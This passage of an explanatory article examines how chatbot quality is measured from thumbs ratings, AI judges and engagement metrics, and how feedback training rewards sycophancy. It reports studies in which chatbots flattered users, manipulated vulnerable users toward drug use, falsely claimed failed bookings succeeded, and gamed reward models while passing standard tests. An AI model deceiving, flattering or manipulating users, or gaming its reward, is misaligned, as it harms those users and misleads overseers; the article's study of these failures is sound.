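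Next, the researchers simulated users who rated only some of the answers. For each topic, satisfied users responded at a rate drawn at random between 2% and 12%, and dissatisfied users responded at 1 to 10 times that rate, with the multiple also drawn at random. Every simulated rating was honest. About 17% of answers received a rating, several times the rate the researchers cite for real products.

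They compared simple averaging and weighting with five Bayesian models.

| Method | What the chance of a response may depend on | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Nothing | 26.2% | none given |
| Weighting by topic | Topic | 37.9% | none given |
| Basic Bayesian model | Topic | 36.4% | 33.1–39.5% |
| One quality level and one pair of response rates for all traffic | Satisfaction | 37.1% | 18.7–58.6% |
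| Quality varies by topic, one pair of response rates | Satisfaction | 84.7% | 83.2–86.0% |
| Quality and response rates vary by topic, loose priors | Topic and satisfaction | 30.0% | 14.0–52.7% |
| Quality and response rates vary by topic, informed priors | Topic and satisfaction | 54.8% | 37.6–72.0% |

Weighting corrected about a third of the error. Its weights depended only on topic, so this also tested post-stratification. The basic Bayesian model likewise assumed that, within a topic, users who gave feedback were representative of those who didn't. It did no better, and its narrow interval made the estimate look more precise than it was. Only the informed model's interval contained the true value.

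The informed model used two priors about how users respond. One put the response rate of satisfied users at around 7%, most likely between 4% and 11%. The other put k at around 2.5, most likely between 1.4 and 4.6. The researchers gave the model no specific information about quality. In 50 repeats of the simulation with new response rates, the informed model's interval always contained the true figure, while the basic model's never did. However, the informed model's intervals were typically 40 percentage points wide, and its central estimate was too low in 45 of the 50 runs.

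Much of the improvement came from the assumed value of k. Putting the simple average of 26.2% and a k of 2.5 into the inversion formula gives 47%, without topics or a Bayesian model. The informed and basic models predicted the feedback almost equally well, so a developer who chose between them by how well they fit the data, as is usual, could easily miss that the informed model was better.

The test also favoured the informed model. Its prior for satisfied users was centred on 7%, the midpoint of the range from which the simulator drew their response rates. A developer working with real users would be unlikely to guess so well. The researchers also dropped about half of the answers because the grouping software couldn't match their prompts to a topic, but in a real product the quality of those conversations would still matter. Because GPT-4 supplied the labels, the test could show only whether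 a method recovered GPT-4's verdicts, which may differ from those of users.

The informed model did worse than weighting when its assumption about k was wrong. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond in the simulation, the informed model was off by 12.5 percentage points and weighting by 0.2. When dissatisfied users could be up to 3 times as likely to respond, the informed model was off by 4.4 points and weighting by 11.8, and at up to 30 times the errors were 12.9 and 31.2 points. The informed model is therefore reasonable for a developer with good grounds to believe that unhappy users respond more, but it can't establish that they do.

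A more serious problem is that, for new products, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest centring the prior for k on the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up, which assumes that quality is about 50%. Putting that k into the inversion formula always gives exactly 50%, whatever the ratings are. They argue that their priors are wide enough to absorb the error, but the ratings alone can't correct a badly centred k, so the estimate would tend to be too low for an excellent chatbot and too high for a terrible one. They also recommend checking the result against a small set of conversations that people have judged, which is much safer.

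### Asking a random sample

A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by choosing conversations at random and asking the users whether they were satisfied. The sample should be of conversations rather than users, because true quality is measured as a share of conversations. A random sample of users would give someone with one chat as much weight as someone with 500.

Random invitations remove the bias in who gets asked, but people can still ignore them. Suppose a developer invites 2,000 users, 600 answer, and 80% of those are satisfied. The satisfied share of all 2,000 could then be anywhere from 24%, if all 1,400 silent users were dissatisfied, to 94%, if they were all satisfied. This method of worst-case bounds, associated with the economist Charles Manski, requires no assumption about why people stayed silent.

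The gap between the bounds always equals the share of people who didn't answer. If 90% of the 2,000 had answered, again with 80% satisfied, the true satisfaction rate would lie between 72% and 82%, though sampling error could widen that range by up to about 2 points at either end. For the ordinary thumbs ratings in the million-conversation example, the bounds are 0.8% and 99.2%.

A mild assumption can narrow the range a lot. Suppose that, with 600 answers, the developer assumes the odds of being satisfied among silent users are between half and twice the odds among those who answered. Then between 67% and 89% of the silent users are satisfied, and between 71% and 86% of the whole group. Anyone who disagrees with the factor of two can redo the calculation with their own.

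Following up with some of the silent users is usually more useful than sending out more invitations. Suppose the developer picks 200 of the 1,400 silent users at random and pays or phones them until they all reply. If 65% of them are satisfied, the estimate for the whole group is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 65% = 69.5%, with a standard error of under 3 points. If only 160 of the 200 reply, and 65% of those are satisfied, the worst-case bounds are 60% and 74%, a range of 14 points instead of 70. The follow-up can also reach people who have stopped using the product, if the company still has their contact details. Payment and delay may affect what people say, so this method works best soon after the conversation.

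Many surveys fall short of this. The volunteers in the LaunchCast study rated random songs, but they had joined by clicking a link in the player, so they were still self-selected. Video platforms that ask viewers to answer satisfaction questionnaires have a similar problem. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes the answers as extremely sparse and notes that some earlier work used inverse-probability weighting to correct for response bias.

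A good survey can also make the everyday ratings more useful. If the survey puts quality at 80% in a week when the dashboard shows 50%, the developer can infer that k is 4 and use that value in later weeks. Applying it to a new version of the chatbot would be risky, because a new version can change who complains.

### Using an AI model to judge every conversation

A developer can have an AI model read conversations and decide whether the answers were satisfactory, instead of asking users. A model judge can score every conversation or a random sample, so the scores don't depend on which users click the feedback buttons. But the judge's mistakes don't cancel out when the scores are averaged.

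Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that accepts 90% of good answers and also, wrongly, 30% of bad ones. Its average score is

score = 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q)

A chatbot with a true quality of 50% would score 60%, and one with 80% would score 78%. The judge flatters the weaker chatbot and slightly underrates the better one, so a 30-point improvement looks like 18 points. If the developer knows the judge's error rates, it can solve for quality:

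q = (score − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also give false positives and false negatives.

The developer must measure the judge's error rates on answers that people have rated. In one example from Lee and colleagues, it takes about 200 such answers to get an interval less than 10 points wide. But a developer who has 200 human verdicts on randomly chosen conversations could average them and not use the judge. On votes from Arena, the researchers found that direct averaging was more precise than the corrected scores of any of the seven judges they tried, even if the judges could score unlimited answers.

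Their formula shows how accurate a judge must be before the correction is worth using. If true quality is 80% and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it must be right about 89% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini met the required standard on an easier benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closest on the Arena votes. Better models should meet this standard more often, but people disagree about which answer is better, which limits how well any judge can predict their votes.

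### Combining a judge with thumbs ratings

A judge may be more useful when combined with ratings that users have already volunteered. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs only the judge's error rates on good and bad answers. Lee and colleagues show that it doesn't matter if bad answers are over-represented among the labelled ones, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on unlabelled answers.

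In the million-conversation example, the developer could run the judge on the 8,000 conversations with a thumbs-up and the 8,000 with a thumbs-down. Suppose it accepts 90% of the thumbs-up conversations, 30% of the thumbs-down conversations, and 78% of all conversations. The correction gives (78% − 30%) / (90% − 30%) = 80%, which is right. The developer doesn't need to know k because the judge also scored the silent conversations.

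The weak point is the assumption that the judge is as accurate on silent conversations as on rated ones. People tend to click thumbs-down when something has gone badly wrong, and a judge may find those failures easier to spot than the mild disappointments that users leave unrated. If the judge accepts 50% of the unrated unsatisfactory conversations, instead of 30%, the corrected estimate rises to about 86%. The developer would need some verdicts from silent users to discover this.

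Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, is less suitable for volunteered ratings. In its simplest form, it starts with the average of the human labels and adds the difference between the judge's average on all conversations and its average on the labelled ones. Here that gives 50% + (78% − 60%) = 68%. The method assumes the labelled conversations are representative, which is true of a random sample but not of thumbs ratings.

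### When judges misread what users want

Some judges can barely tell which answers users will like. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four of them on the output of a research assistant that tailors its reports to each person. For every output a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked. The judges saw the same material as the user, including the user's papers, and six worked examples. They still predicted satisfaction no better than a rule that always guessed "liked". Don-Yehiya and colleagues found with revised answers that a judge can also miss a problem the user has explicitly pointed out.

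Judges can instead look for signs of satisfaction in what the user writes next, but many users give none. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, *WildFeedback* (2024) found such signs in about 12.8% of the conversations that had more than one exchange. This brings back selection bias, since users who write "thank you" or "that's wrong" may differ from those who don't comment on the answer.

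It is also hard to tell from users' next messages whether they were satisfied. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a model to label these messages as good, bad or unknown. The model's labels matched those of human annotators only slightly better than chance, and the annotators didn't agree much with one another either. The researchers also checked the model on about 60,000 ChatGPT answers that had both a thumbs rating and a follow-up message. After a thumbs-up, the model was 9.5 times as likely to label the next message good as bad. After a thumbs-down, the two labels were about equally likely, so such a model would miss many unhappy users.

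### Comparing versions with a judge

A judge's errors can also differ from one chatbot to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) showed this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points less accurate. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

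Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the comparison worse. Gemma now appeared 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded a Gemma lead. The correction divides by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for good and bad answers, so a small difference magnifies the effect of any mismatch in the error rates.

Fiedler correctly identified Gemma as the better model with a refined form of prediction-powered inference, which used separate human labels for each model and gave the judge less weight when it was unreliable. But the estimated lead was 14.9 points, and the interval of 6 to 24 points did not include the true figure. Stronger judges would probably do better on these questions, but a new chatbot version with more convincing mistakes could still mislead them. Each new version therefore needs its own random sample of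 human verdicts, and Fiedler advises using such data to check the judge's error rates before relying on its comparisons.

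## When ratings reward pleasing answers over good ones

Suppose a shopper wants an 8K television and asks a shop's chatbot which of three models is 8K. None of them is, but the chatbot recommends one anyway. The shopper clicks thumbs-up, orders the television and discovers the mistake when it arrives. The thumbs-up was sincere but misleading, and it would have been just as misleading if every other customer had rated the chatbot too.

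True quality therefore depends on when users judge a conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used shopping cases like this one to study the problem. Their argument amounts to a simple sum:

rating now = rating once the outcome is known + misplaced optimism

A chatbot can get a higher immediate rating by giving better advice or by making users more hopeful than they should be, and training on these ratings rewards both.

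People often ask chatbots about things they can't check, such as a contract clause or a medical symptom. A wrong answer may cause no visible trouble for years, and some mistakes are never discovered.

People also like to hear that they are right. Suppose two versions of a chatbot each have a million conversations, and every user gives a rating. In 900,000 of the conversations, the versions do equally well and 80% of users approve. In the other 100,000, the user is mistaken. One version corrects these users and 50% of them approve, while the other agrees with them and 80% approve. Overall, the candid version scores 77% and the agreeable one 80%. Correcting for response rates can't reverse this result, because every user gave a rating.

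### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally released such a version in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of each user, and fresher data.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

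Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. But changes to a reward that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a candid answer beats a flattering one by 0.1 on the main signal, while a new signal favours the flattering answer by 0.3. If the new signal gets 15% of the total weight, the candid answer still wins, by 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.04. A second new signal with the same weight and bias would also be harmless by itself. With both, the candid answer loses, since 0.70 × 0.1 − 0.30 × 0.3 = −0.02.

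Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to decide whether a few testers' unease outweighed the good results, and it chose to launch the model.

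The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data, user feedback and other signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

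It is uncertain how much of this was due to the thumbs ratings. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account dated 2 May, it wrote more cautiously that the combined changes "may have played a part", that the thumbs data probably amplified the effect, and that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to train the same model without it and compare the two. Neither account describes such an experiment.

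OpenAI also changed its launch rules so that problems with personality, deception, reliability or hallucination (invented facts) can now block a launch. The company committed to acting on testers' impressions or indirect measurements even when the A/B test looks good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, and for some releases it planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. These users will be self-selected, so their average rating won't mean much, but their written comments may still reveal a problem.

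A handful of testers could reasonably have overruled the A/B test, even though it covered far more people, because adding more users to it would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

### Experiments on agreement

Researchers had found signs of the underlying preference well before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They described each pair by 23 features and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's existing beliefs made an answer more likely to win, and was consistently among the best predictors of the result. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

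That analysis can't rule out some unmeasured difference between the answers, as randomised experiments can. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one, 800 people in the United States discussed a real past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a chatbot that took their side, and half got one that didn't.

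People whose chatbot took their side rated its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it more and rated themselves 0.61 points more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were more convinced that they had been right (by 1.03 points) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by 0.49 points).

In the live chats, the supportive chatbot may sometimes have been correct. Two further experiments, with 1,605 participants, address this by using four disputes from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person telling the story to be in the wrong. Participants imagined themselves as that person in one of the disputes, without knowing the verdict. They rated a reply that sided with them higher than one that followed the readers' judgement, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 points in the other.

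Users don't seem to notice when a chatbot is being sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that people were about equally likely to call the chatbot objective whether or not it had sided with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants even rated sycophantic models as less biased. A survey question such as "Was this answer fair?" would therefore not detect sycophancy.

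The size of the effect is harder to interpret. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whereas a tactful adviser would do neither. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore come from dislike of a scolding chatbot, and comparing flattery with gentle honesty might show a smaller gap.

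### When agreement is deserved

Agreeing with users isn't always a fault, since they are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement in three human preference datasets. The first consists of votes by visitors to Arena. The second, HH-RLHF, part of which Sharma and colleagues had used, comes from crowdworkers who judged answers as if they had asked the questions themselves. The third, Community Alignment, comes from annotators in five countries.

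An AI grader assessed whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched human experts' about 92% of the time. The table gives the researchers' results in percentage points, as the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Arena votes | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
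|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak. In more than half of the Arena comparisons, the two answers agreed with the user to the same degree. Much of the preference is for agreement with valid claims, which a good answer should agree with. These findings undercut the theory that chatbots flatter people because raters always reward flattery.

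The 23.4-point figure for Arena is the worrying one because it concerns people who were wrong about a moral or personal matter, and the voters were ordinary users asking their own questions, much like those who click thumbs buttons. The figure is also imprecise. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and at that size chance alone would typically shift the margin by about 7 points. The two answers in an Arena vote also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have won for other reasons, such as clearer writing.

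If most users in the training data are right, agreeing with them is usually correct, but the model may learn simply that agreement is rewarded. It may then agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking the data by type of claim and reweighting it before training.

They also found an AI judge can cause the same problem. They looked for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour agreement, then trained a small model on the judge's scores. When the scoring instructions emphasised those values, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played them down. Values picked at random had no consistent effect.

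Memory also affects how readily models agree with users, as OpenAI suspected. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points when a profile of the user appeared just before the question.

### How real users rated risky conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, connects ratings with possible harm outside the laboratory. The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their own moral judgements, or lead them to act against their values. For example, a user might ask whether a partner is being manipulative, and Claude might say yes after hearing only the user's side.

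In a random sample of conversations, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Milder cases were more common and clustered in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across all subjects, so it wasn't merely because people rate personal chats more generously than coding sessions.

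The ratings were lower when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers identified such cases partly by expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up.

Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Most of them continued to hold those beliefs, so they saw no reason to complain.

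The study can't show that the risky answers caused the high ratings. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. Anthropic also warns that the conversations users choose to rate tend to be ones that went notably well or badly. People who have just received emphatic support may be especially likely to leave a rating.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model would share the users' preference for disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Then they let a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness choose the best answer from larger and larger batches. If it had favoured disempowering answers, they would have become more common as the batches grew, but their share hardly changed. This reward model neither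 amplified the problem, as the thumbs ratings alone might have, nor reduced it.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far a chatbot would go to get a thumbs-up, five months before the GPT-4o update. Because experimenting on vulnerable people would be unethical, they used other language models to simulate the users and provide feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and trained it on this feedback in rounds, collecting new ratings from the simulated users after each round.

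In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a faulty tool whose errors the user couldn't see. The researchers also simulated people who were unsure whether to try something risky, and people who asked about politics in a way that revealed their opinions.

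Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence and drug use. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of travelling. The advice chatbot left out the dangers, and the political chatbot agreed with extreme views.

All the simulated users in these runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy runs with only 2% of users vulnerable in this way. Background information made these users seem gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the other 98% seem independent. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users' harmful plans and to give everyone else sensible advice. It could still tell the groups apart when the cues were unrelated to gullibility.

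Suppose 80% of ordinary users give a thumbs-up to sensible advice and 10% give one to encouragement. Among vulnerable users, the figures are 30% and 90%.

| What the chatbot does | Overall thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 80.2% |

If the model couldn't tell users apart, the 98% would protect the vulnerable 2%, because encouraging everyone would ruin the chatbot's ratings. A model that can tell them apart can encourage only the vulnerable users, which raises its score without lowering its ratings from anyone else. More personal information makes vulnerable users easier to identify. This is one way user feedback is riskier than ratings from paid annotators, about whom the model usually has no information.

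### Why averages and ordinary tests miss it

On a dashboard, the chatbot in this example has improved by 1.2 points. An A/B test with enough users would confirm the improvement, and most developers would release the new version. If a developer read 100 random conversations, only about two would involve vulnerable users.

Standard tests are even worse at detecting the harmful behaviour, because their questions don't contain the cues that trigger it. When Williams and colleagues ran their models through published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, even the models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as the original model. The therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference.

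The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. But it improved the test scores, so a developer relying on them would have thought the problem was solved.

The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions, including one that used the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to recognise. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful answers, but the chatbot still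 learned bad habits from borderline ones that got through.

When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering a vulnerable user, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for that person, so reading the reasoning didn't settle the matter either.

The company that trains a model can still check conversations of the kind used in training, where an AI judge recognised the blatant cases in the therapy and political settings. Outsiders who lack those conversations can't run this check.

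### How far the simulation carries over

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows what training does with such users, but it can't show how many real people resemble them. The researchers concede that the setting with risky decisions was unrealistic, because the harmful choice always turned out pleasantly.

Real feedback is also much sparser. If 2% of a million conversations involve vulnerable users and 1% of those conversations get a rating, the developer has 200 ratings that could teach a model to target those users. That might be too few, especially when other reward signals discourage that behaviour. But a company with a billion conversations would have 200,000, and people who deliberately plant ratings could add more.

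Model size doesn't seem to explain the result, since Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, though these are small models by current standards. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because their attempts to train over longer conversations were too unstable.

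Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who checked their answers to factual and coding questions. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, which used live users, the chatbot learned to say goodbye too often. That is a form of gaming, but much less serious than encouraging drug use.

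### What thumbs ratings get right

Many users can check an answer quickly. Software development accounts for about 40% of Claude conversations, and a programmer whose program crashes knows the code was bad. Ratings on such tasks deserve more trust than ratings of relationship advice, and an AI developer could reasonably give them more weight in training.

A thumbs-down often marks a real fault, which is why OpenAI still called the signal useful after the GPT-4o failure. User feedback was also among the evidence that persuaded the company to withdraw the update. But it can be hard to tell what a thumbs-down refers to. In the simulated booking setting, users tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted that the tool had failed. An engineer who read those conversations would see that the tool was at fault and repair it. Automatic training instead penalized the chatbot for mentioning the error,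 which taught it to lie.

This suggests using thumbs-down ratings first to find conversations worth investigating. Automatically penalizing answers that get a thumbs-down works best when the answer itself was at fault.

### Asking again later

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Liang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that later ratings can help. They trained two shopping chatbots on ratings from a language model playing the customer. One chatbot learned from ratings given right after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after the simulated customer had made a decision and seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirements.

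The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about three products whose features were hidden. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

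| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

With about 100 people per chatbot, the 0.05-point difference in the first ratings could easily be due to chance. An A/B test based on those ratings would have found the chatbots equally good. Using the sum at the start, the first chatbot's 3.74 includes 1.09 points of misplaced optimism, while the second chatbot's rating includes almost none.

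Simulated outcomes save the developer from waiting for real ones, and they can be useful even if the simulation is imperfect. Liang and colleagues argue that as long as the simulator isn't given what the chatbot told the customer, the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by lying. An inaccurate simulator would still add errors, but it wouldn't specifically reward deception.

The experiment was an easy case, however, because the conversations used prewritten answers, nobody risked their own money, and a product either met the requirement or didn't. Career advice may take years to show results, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome. Late ratings also make developers wait, and they bring back selection bias because people who have abandoned the chatbot are harder to reach.

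Even a perfectly timed rating won't reflect a mistake the user never discovers, as with the Claude users who held on to false beliefs. Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by asking about facts instead of satisfaction. The developer of a travel assistant could ask "Did you receive a booking confirmation?" instead of "Were you happy with the answer?", and might be able to check the booking directly. Personal advice is harder to evaluate. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people who were told they were right became less willing to make amends. Asking them a month later whether the advice was good might only confirm that they still agreed with it. To learn more, a researcher would have to ask the other person in the conflict.

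## Engagement metrics and how systems exploit them

Ratings depend on what users choose to say. Developers can instead measure how much people use a product, which gives them data on nearly every user but is hard to interpret. For example, three people who each send a chatbot 40 messages in one evening look equally engaged in the logs. One may be enjoying an interactive story, while another keeps asking for a spreadsheet formula and still doesn't have one that works. The third may believe that the neighbours are spying, and the chatbot keeps agreeing.

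The third conversation resembles real ones. *Who's in Charge?* describes a group of conversations, often 30 to 50 exchanges or longer, in which Claude confirmed users' claims of persecution and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The users kept asking for more confirmation and their stories grew more elaborate with each answer, so the conversations may have been long because they were going badly.

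*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives a mathematical account of how use and benefit come apart, for people who consume online content one item at a time. At first a user gains something from each item. Later there is nothing left to gain, but the user may carry on anyway because the content is hard to put down. If W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing, then on average

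length = useful items + extra items

benefit = useful items × (value per item − W) − extra items × W

Suppose each useful reply from a chatbot is worth 3 and W is 1. A session with 10 useful replies has a length of 10 and a benefit of 20. If the chatbot then holds the user's attention for 4 more replies that are worth nothing, the length rises to 14 and the benefit falls to 16. The chatbot could also spread the same help over 20 replies worth 1.5 each, which would give the session a length of 20 and a benefit of 10.

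### How Meta counts use

In Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* project, Nie and colleagues openly set out to increase how much people used the company's AI characters. The characters are meant for entertainment and company, so heavy use is closer to the product's purpose than it would be for a tax assistant. The team tested each new version for seven days, typically giving it to 10% of users and comparing them with another 10% who kept the current version.

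Breadth is the share of periods in which a user is active, averaged over everyone in the group, whereas depth is total use divided by the number of people who engaged at all. If 50 users send 20 messages a week and another 50 send 2, the total is 1,100 messages and depth is 11. If a new version then drives away all the light users and the heavy users carry on as before, total use falls to 1,000 messages, but it is divided among only 50 people. Depth rises to 20, which looks like an 82% improvement even though the developer has lost half its users.

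Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the version people receive affects who keeps engaging. Dividing by everyone in the group, including those who left, would solve the problem, since messages per person fall from 11 to 10. Breadth would also fall when the light users leave, from 43% to 36% if heavy users chat on five days a week and light users on one.

Depth can also fall when a product becomes more popular. Suppose the original group had also included 50 people who never chatted, and a new version led each of them to send 2 messages. Total use would rise to 1,200 messages, while depth would drop from 11 to 8.

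Breadth has a different weakness, because one message a day counts as much as a hundred. A developer could raise it with daily reminders, even if most people replied with a single word.

### When predicted engagement rose and real engagement did not

Meta tested eight versions after the characters' public launch in July 2024, and the table covers the last five. The two right-hand columns give the share of comparisons in which Meta's reward model ranked the new version's reply above its predecessor's, first on conversations from ordinary users and then on those from Meta's testers.

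| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Preferred on user traffic | Preferred on internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

V11 and V14 had the largest gains in breadth, and their depth rose too, so a loss of light users is unlikely to explain their success. Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements on both metrics, but their detailed results show both rising in only six. In V8, the first of the eight, breadth fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

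V12's high predicted score did not translate into an improvement with real users. That lack of improvement is more informative than the small decline in depth, which is only just distinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval from about −5.6% to −0.2%.

Meta's explanation is that training had pushed V12 towards kinds of replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. The reward model had been trained on particular samples of user conversations, and V12 had become good at getting high scores from it on similar ones. In the same kind of comparison on internal traffic, V12 lost more than half the time.

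After this failure the team set its 65% ceiling on win rates, with 60% as the ideal. The paper reports that V13 to V15 all stayed within this ceiling, but by its own figures V14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic. V11, released before the rule existed, had reached 66.5%. A strictly applied ceiling would have blocked V11 and V14, the two versions that increased breadth the most.

The gap between the two kinds of traffic looks like a better warning. It was 27 percentage points for V12, 11 for V14 and 3 for V11, and only V12 clearly lost on internal traffic. Meta also monitors this gap. But with only one failure, nobody can say how large a gap is dangerous.

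### Why Meta doesn't train directly on predicted reactions

Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on annotators' choices, as well as models to predict what users would do, such as give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes. In a small study, these two predictions mostly agreed with the annotator-based model about which versions were better. The team still found them unsuitable as a direct training target, for four reasons.

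One problem is delayed feedback. A character may need to ask a clarifying question before it can give a good answer, but users tend to give the thumbs-up to the answer and not to the question. The predictor therefore learns to score long, concrete replies above useful questions.

Users also tend to give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when the character is likely to be thanking them or wishing them good night. A predictor trained on these ratings then gives the pleasantries high scores. The same fault led Meta's chatbot, which was trained on heart reactions, to say goodbye too often.

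Ratings also differ by task. For example, romantic role-play and image requests get different proportions of positive and negative reactions. A model can therefore predict reactions fairly well by recognising the task, without learning which of two replies to the same request is better. A chatbot trained on such predictions might steer people towards tasks that get better ratings if it could influence the subject.

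The fourth problem is the user's earlier mood. Someone who has been happy for ten messages will probably react well to the eleventh, even if it is dull. The predictors relied too much on signs of earlier satisfaction and too little on the latest reply.

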